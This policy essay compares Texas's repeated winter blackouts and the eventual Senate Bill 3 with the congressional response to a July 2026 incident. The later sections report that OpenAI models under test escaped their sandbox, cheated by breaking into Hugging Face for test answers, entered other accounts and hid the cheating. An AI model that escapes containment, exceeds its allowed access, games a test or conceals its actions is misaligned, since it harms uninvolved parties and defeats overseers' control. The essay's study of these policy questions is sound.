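When federal investigators presented their findings in September 2011, commissioner John Norris emphasized that this time the lesson would be learned, Breaking Energy reported. Ten years later, FERC and NERC's *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021) found that over 40 percent of the plant owners questioned in ERCOT and a neighboring southern region had not adopted specific recommendations from 2011 or from NERC's voluntary guideline. The 2021 investigators calculated that protecting instruments and wind turbine blades could have prevented about two-thirds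 of the capacity losses caused by freezing in ERCOT. In the neighboring region, six inches of uninsulated tubing contributed to the shutdown of an 899-megawatt gas unit.

Argonne National Laboratory's *Feb. 2021 Electricity Blackouts and Natural Gas Shortages in Texas* (2021) found the 2021 failures extremely similar to those in 1989 and 2011, and to those during a smaller freeze in 2014.

### What happened to the 2011 recommendations

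Senate Bill 1133 became law in Texas in June 2011. It required power companies to submit their emergency plans to the Public Utility Commission and told the commission to review them. FERC and NERC called this a starting point and urged states to go further by requiring winter plans and considering penalties for noncompliance, but Texas didn't do so for ten years.

ERCOT had companies declare before each winter that they had finished their preparations, but it set no minimum standard for what those preparations had to include. In 2021, about 82 percent of the companies that had made this declaration had at least one unit fail or lose output because of freezing. Across the wider region hit by the storm, 81 percent of freezing failures happened at temperatures the plants were supposedly designed to withstand.

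NERC also considered a compulsory national standard in 2012, but owners objected and it settled for a voluntary guideline. FERC and NERC quote one objector who argued that it might be another 30 years before a freeze as bad as 2011, but the next came ten years later, in 2021. Others asked who would pay for the work and said that the market should compensate plants for it.

It was reasonable to question the cost of winter protection. A plant owner has to pay for it every year, whether or not a severe freeze comes, and most of the benefit goes to customers who would otherwise lose power. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas estimated that the electricity customers went without in 2021 was worth $4.3 billion. If such a freeze came once every ten years, preventing the outages would be worth up to $430 million a year. The $4.3 billion excludes deaths and is far below the bank's estimate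 of $80 billion to $130 billion in total economic losses. Texas as a whole had a strong case for paying for protection, but no single owner would have saved anything close to those amounts.

El Paso is a partial comparison because it is in Texas but outside the ERCOT grid, and its utility is a regulated monopoly that can recover approved costs from its customers. In 2011 El Paso Electric had to cut off 253,000 customers. It then invested in winter protection and a new plant that could burn gas or oil, and in 2021 only a few thousand customers lost power, most of them briefly. The city was also much warmer in 2021 than in 2011, so the equipment faced an easier test. Still, owners seem more likely to keep following safety advice when they can charge customers for doing so.

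### A separate grid

Texas keeps its grid separate largely to avoid federal control. The Federal Power Act of 1935 gave the federal government authority over electricity sold across state lines, so Texas utilities agreed not to send power out of the state. ERCOT still has only a few small connections to other grids. As a result, Texas rather than FERC decides how its wholesale market works and how generators are paid.

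ERCOT's separation from neighboring grids made the 2021 blackouts worse because it could import only a little over 1,000 megawatts. The two grid operators to its north and east together imported nearly 13,000 megawatts from regions farther east, and their blackouts lasted hours instead of days. Texas's immediate neighbors were also short of power, so larger connections would not have solved the whole problem, but they could have brought in some electricity from farther away.

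The Texas grid's separation from its neighbors explains much less about why plants were unprepared. Congress gave FERC authority over the grid's reliability in 2005, so a mandatory federal winter standard could have covered Texas after 2011. Plants outside Texas had also ignored the advice. In the Southwest Power Pool, the grid to the north, 15 percent of generating units had no winter plan, compared with 7 percent in ERCOT.

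ERCOT's market pays generators for the electricity they sell, while some other grids also pay plants for being available. In Texas, very high prices during shortages are supposed to reward plants for being ready. The price limit was $3,000 per megawatt-hour in 2011 and $9,000 in 2021. At $9,000, a 500-megawatt plant that ran for 70 hours and had not sold its power in advance would have taken in $315 million. A plant that had promised power and failed to deliver it might have to buy replacement electricity at the same price.

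Those incentives were large, but they depended on an event that an owner might not expect to see for decades. They also weaken as more plants prepare, because prices reach the limit only when many plants fail. Paying plants to be available doesn't guarantee that they will be, either. PJM, the large eastern grid, makes such payments, but roughly a quarter of its generating capacity was out of service during a winter storm in December 2022.

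### How gas and electricity failed together

Texas relies heavily on natural gas for electricity, and much of the gas industry relies on electricity. In 2021 the two systems failed together:

1. Small amounts of water come up with the gas from a well. In severe cold this water freezes and blocks the flow. Icy roads also stop trucks from emptying the tanks that collect it, which can force a well to shut down.
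2. With less gas entering the pipelines, pressure falls. Homes need more gas for heating at the same time, and many power plants have contracts that let suppliers cut them off first.
3. Gas-fired plants shut down or reduce their output, on top of the plants that have frozen.
4. ERCOT orders blackouts, and utilities cut power to some of the wells, processing plants and compressors that supply the remaining gas.

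Texas gas production fell by about 70 percent at its lowest point in 2021. Gas supply problems caused 27 percent of power plant failures across the affected region, second only to freezing. Only 29 percent of the gas-fired units with fuel problems had firm contracts for both gas and pipeline delivery.

Gas shortages caused only a small part of the 2011 blackouts, but investigators found that blackouts could also reduce the gas supply. Among the producers they surveyed, power cuts accounted for more than a quarter of lost output in two of the state's main gas fields. The investigators recommended that utilities identify important gas facilities and decide how far to protect them from blackouts. In 2021 most of the gas facilities that investigators surveyed still had no such protection, and some operators had never told their utility that their facilities needed it.

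The grid came close to total collapse early on February 15, 2021. American grids run at a frequency of 60 hertz, which drops when demand exceeds supply. If the frequency had stayed at or below 59.4 hertz for nine minutes, another 17,000 megawatts of generation could have disconnected automatically to protect equipment. It stayed below that level for more than four minutes before ERCOT's power cuts brought it back up. Restoring power after a complete blackout might have taken weeks, because most power plants need electricity from the grid to restart.

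### Wind turbines or gas?

Politicians began arguing about the cause while people were still without power. Governor Greg Abbott told Fox News that wind and solar failures had left the state short of electricity, though he acknowledged elsewhere that gas and other plants had failed too. Photographs of frozen turbines spread widely, and each side had an explanation that suited its existing views on energy.

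Wind turbines froze, and wind farms made up 27 percent of the 1,045 generating units that had problems in Texas and neighboring states. Gas-fired units made up 58 percent, coal units 6 percent and solar units 2 percent. These are shares of the number of units, not of lost output, and a working wind farm may produce very little on a calm winter night.

ERCOT had planned on about 7,070 megawatts of wind power at the winter peak. During the three worst days it got an average of 3,100, and at one point only about 500. Wind was about 4,000 megawatts short on average, while ERCOT was cutting off as much as 20,000 megawatts of demand. Even if wind had produced as much as planned, Texas would still have had the largest controlled blackout in American history.

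Center of the American Experiment's *Here's What Happened* makes a better argument against wind and solar, which is that dependence on them had already exposed Texas to blackouts whenever demand was high and their output was low. It cites two close calls in August 2019. Wind and solar do need backup for such times, but in 2021 much of the backup froze or ran out of fuel. The grid had failed in the same way in 1989, when Texas had almost no wind power. Like other plant owners, wind farm owners in Texas had usually chosen not to buy protection against extreme cold, although manufacturers sold equipment that let turbines run in it.

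### How many people died

The official death toll rose for months. The University of Texas at Austin Energy Institute's *The Timeline and Events of the February 2021 Texas Electric Grid Blackouts* gives an early figure of at least 57. Federal investigators cited a July count of 210, and the final figure was 246. Most victims died of hypothermia, according to EBSCO's *2021 Texas power crisis*. Others died of carbon monoxide poisoning after trying to heat their homes with cars, generators or grills.

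BuzzFeed News published a much higher estimate in May 2021. Its reporters compared all deaths in Texas that week with the number expected from previous years, after allowing for COVID-19, and found about 700 more than expected, with a plausible range of 426 to 978. This method can include deaths that the official count could easily miss, such as that of a heart patient who died because of the cold but whose death certificate did not mention it.

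Both numbers include deaths that the blackouts didn't cause. The official count includes people killed on icy roads, and the estimate includes people the cold would have killed even with the power on. The number of deaths caused by the blackouts is uncertain, but it was probably in the hundreds.

### Senate Bill 3

Texas senators passed Senate Bill 3 on March 29, 2021, six weeks after the blackouts. The House followed on May 24, and Abbott signed the final version on June 8, according to Plural Policy's *SB 3* (2021).

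The bill became narrower before it passed. The Texas Legislature's *Bill Analysis* describes a first version that required winter protection at every power plant, transmission facility, gas facility and pipeline in the state. The final law, the Texas Legislature's *An Act relating to preparing for, preventing, and responding to weather emergencies*, kept firm requirements for electricity companies but gave gas producers more ways to avoid the requirements.

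| | Power plants | Gas wells and processing sites |
|---|---|---|
| Who must prepare | Generators selling into the ERCOT market | Only sites that appear on a state map of the electricity supply chain and that regulators designate as critical |
| Regulator | Public Utility Commission | Railroad Commission, which oversees oil and gas |
| Inspections | By ERCOT | By the Railroad Commission, with the riskiest sites first |
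| If an inspector finds a violation | The owner gets a reasonable time to fix it | The same |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation per day | $1 million per offense, but no more than $5,000 unless the violation is in the most serious class |

Under the new rules for gas, only sites designated as critical had to prepare for bad weather, but a site could be designated as critical only if it was already prepared to operate in it. The Railroad Commission's first draft would have let many companies avoid the designation by filling in a form and paying $150. Senators from both parties were furious, and the commission narrowed the exemption that November. It did not finish the winter protection rule until August 2022, so gas companies went through the first winter after the disaster without one.

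Texas has a huge number of small wells, many of which produce too little gas to justify heaters. Producers had also told investigators in 2011 that better equipment would not help much if trucks could not get through on icy roads. The state could reasonably have exempted small wells without making the duty depend on whether a company said it was ready.

The Public Utility Commission moved faster. In October 2021 it ordered power plants to fix whatever had failed in February and to adopt practices from a consultant's report the state had obtained after the 2011 freeze. Plants had until December 1. ERCOT then inspected about 300 generating units, and the commission's staff sought $7.5 million in penalties from eight companies that had not filed readiness reports. In 2022 the commission added a temperature standard based on each region's weather history. ERCOT also began paying some plants to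 keep backup fuel on site.

FERC approved the first compulsory national standards for winter preparation in August 2021, and they took effect in April 2023. The standards were based mainly on an investigation of a freeze in January 2018, when grid operators narrowly avoided cutting off customers. A third of the plant owners surveyed afterward had no provisions for winter, despite repeated advice to prepare.

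### The winters since 2021

ERCOT has not ordered a winter blackout since Senate Bill 3 became law. In December 2022 it met demand of about 74,000 megawatts during a storm that forced utilities in Tennessee and the Carolinas to cut off customers. Winter demand exceeded 78,000 megawatts in January 2024 and 80,000 in February 2025, both well above the 2021 peak. A large storm in January 2026 broke power lines and caused local outages, but the state had enough generation throughout.

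Better preparation is probably part of the reason. A federal review of the January 2024 storm found that power plants and gas producers had performed better than in the previous two major freezes. But Texas has also built a lot of solar power and more than 10,000 megawatts of batteries since 2021, which help cover short periods of high demand. Batteries would be less useful in a freeze lasting several days, because they usually run for only an hour or two at full power and need spare electricity to recharge.

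No later storm has kept the whole state as cold for as long as the 2021 freeze did, so nobody knows how the gas system would cope with a repeat. The law is a late success for power plants. It is binding, it deals with the fault that investigators had identified twice before, and regulators still inspect for that fault more than five years later. The law is a partial success for gas, because it leaves out many producers and most violations carry small fines.

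### Why the third freeze produced a law

The 2011 and 2021 freezes make an unusually good comparison. Both came in February, while the Texas legislature was in regular session, and Republicans held both chambers and the governorship each time. Investigators found much the same fault in both cases. Timing and party control therefore cannot explain why Texas did so little in 2011, though they may help explain why it could act quickly in 2021.

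The biggest difference between 2011 and 2021 was how much people suffered. For most customers, the 2011 failure meant the inconvenience of a power cut of an hour or two. In 2021 legislators and their neighbors spent days in freezing homes, and more than 14 million people had to boil their water. The final death toll can't have been decisive, because the official count was still only 57 in mid-March, when senators were working on the bill.

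Powerful businesses suffered too. Refineries and chemical plants shut down, and their February output was about half of January's. The Uppsala researchers had suspected that expensive disasters mobilize business interests, and a large part of Texas's most influential industry needed a reliable grid. But gas producers, who belonged to the same industry, had enough influence to weaken the rules that applied to them.

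The earlier failures also made excuses harder to believe. In 2011 an owner could say that the last comparable freeze had been more than twenty years earlier. By 2021, ERCOT had faced two such freezes in ten years, and anyone could see that companies had not followed the earlier recommendations. The legislature replaced ERCOT's board, and all three members of the Public Utility Commission resigned, but new leaders alone would not have protected equipment from the cold.

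The old advice proved useful once someone had the power to enforce it. The commission could write its first rule in four months largely because engineers had already worked out what plants needed to do. The Interior Department had likewise turned a voluntary industry standard into a rule soon after the Deepwater Horizon spill. Texas could have done the same with its winter advice at any time since 1990.

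## What the July 2026 OpenAI and Hugging Face incident produced

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets and had no part in the test. The incident led to hearings, rival bills and a voluntary accord, but by early December Congress had passed no AI safety law in response. The bills had run into obstacles also seen after older disasters. Texas went through three freezes in 31 years before it made power companies prepare for the cold, and AI has a much shorter record of accidents.

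### What happened

OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. It had reduced the safeguards that normally make them refuse such work and ran them in a restricted environment without direct internet access. The models found a way out. They looked for the answers to the test problems instead of solving them, inferred that Hugging Face might have the answers, and broke in to get them. One of the models, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already public. Another was a research prototype that OpenAI says it never meant to release.

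*The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, by Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, describes the incident as the first verified public case of AI models breaking into an uninvolved organization's systems entirely on their own. By their account, the models first tried to leave the test environment around July 9 and attacked Hugging Face from July 11 to 13. Hugging Face stopped the attack and announced it on July 16, without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI found evidence of the escape on July 18 or 19 and said on July 21 that its models had carried out the attack.

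The incident injured nobody, and the known harm was small. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorized access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no sign of tampering with public models or datasets. The company was still checking whether the attack had exposed customers' data. OpenAI (2026) later added that its models had also got into four accounts on four other online services.

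### Attention without victims

The incident fits Birkland's definition of a focusing event fairly well. It was sudden and rare, it pointed to possible future harm, and OpenAI had only two or three days to prepare before everyone else found out. But the harm did not fall on a community that could demand a law. A computer intrusion also leaves very little to film, so television had no images like those of the oil-covered birds after the Exxon Valdez spill.

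Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he saw "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, and the two companies investigated together. Hugging Face also complained that safeguards on commercial AI models had hindered its defense. The models refused to help its staff analyze the attack because they could not tell a defender from an attacker. The company said this was not an argument against safeguards, but it made the incident awkward to cite in support of stricter ones.

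### The rules already in place

In June, a month before the incident, President Trump issued Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary framework for government review of powerful models. Covino and colleagues want the government to make clear that the framework applies when a company starts using a model internally, not only before a planned release. If it were read to cover only planned releases, OpenAI's prototype might never have come up for review, because OpenAI had no plan to release it.

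No federal law required OpenAI to report the escape. California, New York and Illinois have AI safety laws with reporting requirements, but Covino and colleagues think the incident probably fell below their thresholds. Under California's law, for example, developers must report a loss of control over a model only if it causes death or injury. They must also report a model that deceives them, but only if there is evidence of a materially higher risk of catastrophe and the deception happened outside a test designed to bring it out.

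OpenAI could therefore probably choose how much to tell the public. Even where a state law requires a report, a company can submit little more than a summary. The incident exposed a gap in the law, so the absence of a new statute can't be explained by existing rules having been good enough.

### From the first bill to the stall

News of the first bill came on July 23, two days after OpenAI's announcement. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes a proposal to let the government shut down or restrict risky models, sponsored by Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican.

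In September, Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, sent OpenAI 16 questions with a deadline of October 1. *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (ABC News, 2026) described separate inquiries from both parties. Ted Cruz of Texas, the Republican chairman of the commerce committee, was already negotiating a broader safety bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, and John Thune, the Republican majority leader. On September 10, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that a bill might appear as early as the following week.

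The bipartisan talks were already showing signs of trouble. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, had aired her concerns publicly the day before, and on September 11 *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) predicted that the path ahead would be difficult. On September 14, Trump, who had also called the issue a "hoax", wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. The next day Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, said AI companies could regulate themselves, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Both men were responding to the industry's broader warnings about AI, not to the July incident in particular.

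By September 16 the window for action before the November elections was "essentially shut" (Everett and Gold, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, 2026). Some House Democrats asked Johnson to delay the recess until Congress had passed safeguards (CBS News, *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*, 2026), but he had no obligation to schedule anything. On September 29 Cruz and Klobuchar confirmed that there would be no committee action before the election. Cruz said he was frustrated and that any committee vote would have to wait for the lame-duck session, the weeks between the election and the new Congress (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026).

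It is hard to say how much of this the July incident caused. The kill switch bill was a direct response to it. But Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had released their draft House bill in early June, and the Thune–Klobuchar bill grew out of one from the previous Congress. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) describes technology executives issuing their own warnings by September, when Anthropic had disclosed that its agents had also broken into other companies' systems. The July incident probably made senators more willing to discuss proposals that already existed, which fits Kingdon's model.

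### What the bills disagreed about

By the end of September at least five proposals were competing for support.

| Proposal | Main requirements | Federal body in charge | Position at the end of September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obernolte–Trahan | Large developers publish safety frameworks; state laws on AI development give way for three years | Commerce Department | No floor vote |
| Lieu–Moran | Powerful models need a kill switch; government can order a shutdown | Department of Homeland Security | No floor vote |
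| Hawley–Blumenthal | Government program to test advanced AI, including for loss of control | Energy Department | No floor vote |
| Cruz–Klobuchar–Thune | Duty of care; power to block unsafe models; override of state AI laws | Commerce Department | Talks stalled |
| Warner–Schatz | Binding standards; access to models 45 days before release; incident reports | New AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department | Cruz objected to passage |

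Federal preemption was probably the hardest dispute to settle. Cruz wanted national standards to address what he called a patchwork of state laws. Cantwell opposed overriding state laws if the federal standard was too weak, and some safety advocates disliked the Obernolte–Trahan bill for the same reason. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) had reported one safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Negotiators can't settle preemption separately from the rest of a bill, because giving up state laws is only worthwhile if the federal rules are strong. The self-driving car bills had the same problem in 2018 and still have it.

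The bills also differed on whether the government should get access to a model before its release. Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, wanted companies to give the new board access to models 45 days before release. Hawley also supported compulsory testing before deployment. The Obernolte–Trahan bill relied more on requiring companies to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks.

The Senate negotiators considered a "duty of care", a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. Under the version reported in Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), the commerce secretary could ask a company to prove it was taking those steps. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) adds that the government could have stopped a release. With a duty of care, Congress doesn't need to know which precautions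 will make sense in three years, but nobody knows what "reasonable" means until a regulator or court decides, and a company may have released several new models by then.

The lawmakers also disagreed about which agency should be responsible. Trahan wanted the Commerce Department to do the work in public, not "buried inside the national security apparatus". Hawley's bill gave testing to the Energy Department, while Lieu's gave emergency powers to Homeland Security. The choice of agency affects how much the public learns and which committees of Congress oversee the work.

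Senators also disagreed about China. At a hearing on September 30, Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, warned that China would not pause if the United States did. Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, doubted that a government that tightly controls its internet would let AI agents operate unchecked (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). Like the argument about Gulf drilling jobs in 2010, Ernst's argument lets people accept that a danger is real and still oppose a rule because of the harm it would do.

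### Would the bills have helped in July?

Several of the proposals fit the incident poorly. OpenAI was using the models internally, so a right to inspect models 45 days before release would not have applied to a prototype with no release date. An order to shut down the models would have helped only if someone had known they had escaped. According to Covino and colleagues' dates, OpenAI learned of the escape about nine days after the first attempt and five days after the attack ended.

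Rules on internal testing would have been more relevant. Covino and colleagues recommend standardizing how companies report risks from models they use internally, and setting procedures for reporting incidents that involve those models. A duty of care could also have applied, if Congress had written it to cover testing as well as sale. Warner's bill would have required incident reports within 30 days, or within 72 hours for an imminent threat to national security. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly within about three days anyway, so the main benefit would have been to ensure that the next company also disclosed promptly.

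Legislators may sensibly use an incident to deal with bigger risks than the one that caused it. But Congress could pass one of the bills, cite the July incident as the reason, and leave the testing of unreleased models almost as lightly regulated as before.

### September 29

On September 29 Trump and technology executives signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" at the White House. The companies agreed to work with independent auditors, who would assess whether AI systems behaved as their designers intended. They also promised to try to keep their systems from hacking into others in unintended ways, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Trump likened the accord to a constitution. CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026) suggests in its headline that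 the accord has little legal force.

The accord is a substitute measure with one useful feature, the outside auditors. It has no penalties and no regulator. Trump said he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety but did not name any members. The text says that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations." If that happens, legislators can use the accord as a first draft, as the Interior Department did with the oil industry's voluntary standard in 2010.

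Johnson was soon promoting the accord instead of legislation. According to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), he promised after the meeting that Congress would keep "steady hands at the wheel" but did not commit to a bill, and he praised the companies' statement of principles. The accord can't have caused the stall, because the Senate talks had already stopped and Johnson and Trump had opposed new rules two weeks earlier.

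The same day, Warner asked the Senate to pass his bill by unanimous consent, and Cruz objected. He said the bill gave too much authority to the safety board and the Commerce Department, that he wanted a role for independent judges, and that Congress should not legislate hastily. His concern about haste was reasonable, since the bill did not yet have a number. But the draft he was negotiating would reportedly have let the commerce secretary demand proof of safety and let the government block models. He and Warner may have disagreed more about who could check such powers, and about the role of the states, than about whether Washington should have them.

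The Senate never voted on the bill, so nobody knows how many senators would have supported it. Warner said he had not spoken to a single member of either party who thought Congress could do nothing, but that is easy to agree with in conversation. Several senators told Roll Call that Republicans had not discussed AI regulation in any depth at their policy lunch two weeks earlier.

Public opinion was not the obstacle to reform. In a September 17–20 Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73 percent of Americans worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55 percent thought slowing AI development would be good. The poll was taken too early to show whether the accord reassured anyone. In experiments, pledges by other industries have reassured people slightly at most.

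Political donations may have had some influence. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump. But Trump had favored light regulation of AI for some time.

### Loss of control, negligence or hype

People who agree on the facts of the July incident have drawn different lessons from it. Covino and colleagues call it a "clear warning shot", meaning a limited failure that reveals a larger risk, which researchers also call a warning event. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, also called it a "clear warning shot" at the September 30 Senate hearing. Chris Painter, president of the evaluation organization METR, told the senators that about 700 of the roughly 10,000 agents OpenAI had launched took part in the break-in, and that agents spent days trying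 to hide that they had cheated on the test.

If the main problem is loss of control, the remedy is to regulate how companies develop and test models. Hobbhahn recommended independent evaluations throughout development, closer monitoring, and keeping models' reasoning readable to humans. He conceded that researchers have no reliable way to monitor a model whose reasoning people can't follow, so a law could require some of these measures before anyone knows how to carry them out well.

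Hawley sees the incident more as carelessness. He called it reckless for OpenAI to continue testing after detecting the behavior, according to *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* (Stanciuc, 2026). Covino and colleagues mention press reports that somebody had warned OpenAI its training approach could lead to such an incident. It is still unclear when OpenAI detected the activity, because the company says its own security team discovered it but gives no date. Hawley's remedy, "if you break it, you pay for it", is to make companies pay for the damage they cause.

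Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the same hearing that negligence and product liability law might already apply. He wanted Congress to consider strict liability when AI agents cause death, physical injury or damage to critical infrastructure, which would make a company pay even if it had been careful. The July incident caused no death or injury, and Hugging Face may not count as critical infrastructure, so that rule might not have covered it.

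Sceptics think people have exaggerated what happened. News reports, including Fatimah's *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (2026), used the word "rogue". The blog post *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* objects that the agents' roughly 17,600 actions do "not make a rogue AI". It distinguishes what the models did from what the surrounding system allowed them to do. OpenAI had told the models to attack computer systems and had turned down their safeguards, so some aggressive behavior was to be expected.

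OpenAI itself described the models as fixated on a narrow testing goal, which is a useful correction to the idea that they had turned against people. But Painter later testified that the break-in was "just an offshoot" of something more ambitious, and the attempts at concealment are hard to explain as too much enthusiasm for the assigned job. It also made little difference to Hugging Face whether the models that broke in had any wider purpose.

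The incident could have involved both loss of control and negligence, and the evidence supports each to some extent. OpenAI's models did something the company had not intended, and its containment and monitoring were not good enough for models that capable. Blaming OpenAI alone is less convincing than blaming Massey alone was in 2010. Covino and colleagues think the incident could have happened at any leading AI company, and Anthropic's disclosure supports that view.

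Disagreement about the cause does not seem to have delayed legislation much. Unlike the origin of COVID-19, the source of the break-in was publicly known within two weeks. The senators' talks broke down over how far a federal law should go.

### Courts, states and other governments

On September 29, a group called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology responded to the incident by suing OpenAI in a California court under the state's computer-access law. The group wants an injunction barring OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission, and it is not asking for damages. OpenAI says the suit is "completely without merit".

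The case may show whether existing law is enough, as Trump implied when he wrote that the government already had "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over AI companies. Ohm pointed out that criminal laws often require proof that a person intended the act, which is hard to establish when software chose the target. An injunction would bind only OpenAI, but other companies would read it closely.

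California, New York and Illinois could also lower their reporting thresholds so that the next escape triggers a report even if it hurts nobody. Congress would remove that option if it passed a broad override of state AI laws without an equivalent federal requirement.

Singapore proposed a United Nations framework convention on AI safety in September, though the proposal may have had little connection to the July incident. Governments usually need years to negotiate a convention and bring it into force.

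### The new Congress

The Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress in November 2026, so Cruz will no longer decide what the Senate commerce committee considers. Cantwell, who wants independent testing and strong federal standards, is next in line to lead it. In 2010, by contrast, the midterms that followed the mine explosion and the oil spill gave the House to the party less interested in new safety rules.

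Trump can still veto legislation. *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, notes that the new members want strict regulation but argues that a lighter law is the realistic option, since any bill has to survive a veto. Londono would prefer a light law anyway, but is right about the votes, because Senate Democrats will still be four short of ending a filibuster and much further from overriding a veto.

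Hawley is an obvious Republican to approach. Thom Tillis of North Carolina thought some industry standards could become law, but he is retiring. In exchange for signing a bill, the White House would most likely demand an override of state AI laws, the issue Cantwell has been most wary about. Democrats could pass a strict bill and let Trump veto it. They could then campaign on it in 2028, but AI companies would not be bound by it.

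The current Congress ends in early January, and any AI bills it hasn't passed will lapse. Sponsors can still try to attach a short provision to year-end legislation. That worked for pandemic preparedness in 2022 but not for self-driving cars in 2018.

### How long to wait for a verdict

Five months after the incident, it is too early to call the response a failure. The Oil Pollution Act became law about seventeen months after the Exxon Valdez spill, and seventeen months after the July incident would be December 2027. Birkland looks for an event's effects over two years, which would be until July 2028.

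The OpenAI incident happened in the nineteenth month of a two-year Congress, so a bill that needed seventeen months could only pass in the next Congress.

The early signs for AI legislation are not especially good. The Senate passed its version of the oil spill bill within five months of the Exxon Valdez accident, while in 2026 the main Senate negotiators could not agree on a text before the election. The mine rescue law of 2006 and the gun law of 2022 passed quickly because they left out most of what opponents objected to. A narrow AI bill, perhaps one that only required companies to report escapes and break-ins, might have a similar chance. Nobody in the Senate leadership had proposed one by the end of September.

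Waiting will also make it harder to trace a law back to the July incident. AI companies had already disclosed other break-ins by September, and there will probably be more. If Congress passes a law in 2027 after a worse incident, that incident will get most of the credit, even though some of the drafts, and some senators' understanding of them, may have come from the OpenAI case.

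## Which AI incidents would probably end in stalemate

The July 2026 break-in had a known source and hurt nobody, and the bills that followed stalled over state laws and the powers of a regulator. After a different AI incident, reform could stall at another step, or the resulting law could be about something other than AI. Earlier disasters suggest eight features to look for in the first weeks after an incident, before anyone knows how Congress will respond.

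### Features to look for

| Feature of the incident | Step it makes harder | Earlier case | Evidence that it matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear cause | Agreeing on what to regulate | COVID-19 | Moderate, since senators from both parties still backed a bill |
| One company easy to blame | Extending rules to its competitors | Upper Big Branch | Fairly weak, since party loyalty explains the vote better |
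| Harm that is diffuse or only financial | Getting attention | Car crashes compared with plane crashes | Good for attention, weaker for laws |
| Victim or remedy tied to one party | Winning 60 Senate votes | Mass shootings | Strong |
| Rival bill already pending | Agreeing on a text | Self-driving cars in 2018 | Moderate |
| Voluntary code at hand | Persuading legislators that a law is needed | Chemical plant security after 2001 | Weak for the public, moderate for legislators |
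| No drafted proposal | Writing a bill while people still care | Deepwater Horizon | Moderate |
| Fear of losing to China | Winning over members who accept the danger | Senate hearing in September 2026 | Little so far |

One of these features can be enough to cause a stalemate, so adding them up would be misleading. Party division has blocked most federal gun laws even when the cause was obvious and the bills were ready. The parties are less divided over AI, and several of the main 2026 bills had sponsors from both, but a particular incident could change that. If an AI system spread false voting information and one party narrowly won, its members might treat any new rule as an attack on their victory.

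Financial harm can lead to reform or stalemate, depending on who bears it. A loss spread over millions of bank customers gives nobody much reason to lobby, but the Texas blackouts shut down refineries whose owners needed a reliable grid. An AI incident that cost a few large banks billions of dollars might get a faster response than one that harmed many poor people.

The argument that regulation would help China catch up is stronger for some rules than for others. Limiting the training of new models could make American companies lose their lead, while requiring them to report accidents would hardly slow them down.

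Two of the eight features are already present. One is rival bills, which have been pending since at least June, when Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026) described the Obernolte–Trahan draft. The other is voluntary arrangements, namely the September accord and the June executive order's framework, which covers early government access to advanced models, according to Legis1.

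### An attack on power and water systems

Suppose an intruder shuts down power and water in four states for five days. The utilities' records show break-ins at dozens of sites within minutes of each other. Officials suspect a foreign government, which denies involvement. Investigators find code that an AI model probably wrote, but they can't tell which model.

Such an attack would get a lot of attention, and Congress might well pass a law in response. In 2021, criminals broke into the computers of Colonial Pipeline, which then stopped its fuel deliveries to the Southeast for several days. Within weeks, the Transportation Security Administration used its existing powers to order pipeline companies to report attacks. In March 2022, after several other large attacks, Congress required companies in critical industries to report serious ones within 72 hours. Those rules covered the organizations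 that were attacked but not the makers of the tools that criminals use.

An AI-assisted attack could easily have the same result, with new rules for utilities and none for AI developers. Each developer could say that the attackers had used somebody else's model. Utilities would have a reason to blame AI, since they would otherwise have to explain their own weak security. If the evidence pointed to China, many members of Congress would conclude that the United States needed better AI for defense sooner.

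The best evidence would be a developer's records of accounts, requests and commands that matched the times in the utilities' logs. Anthropic had such records in 2025, when it detected a Chinese-linked group using its Claude Code tool to spy on infrastructure in several countries. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) proposes eight criteria for deciding which AI incidents need an international response and tests them on ten cases, including the espionage campaign, which the criteria flagged immediately.

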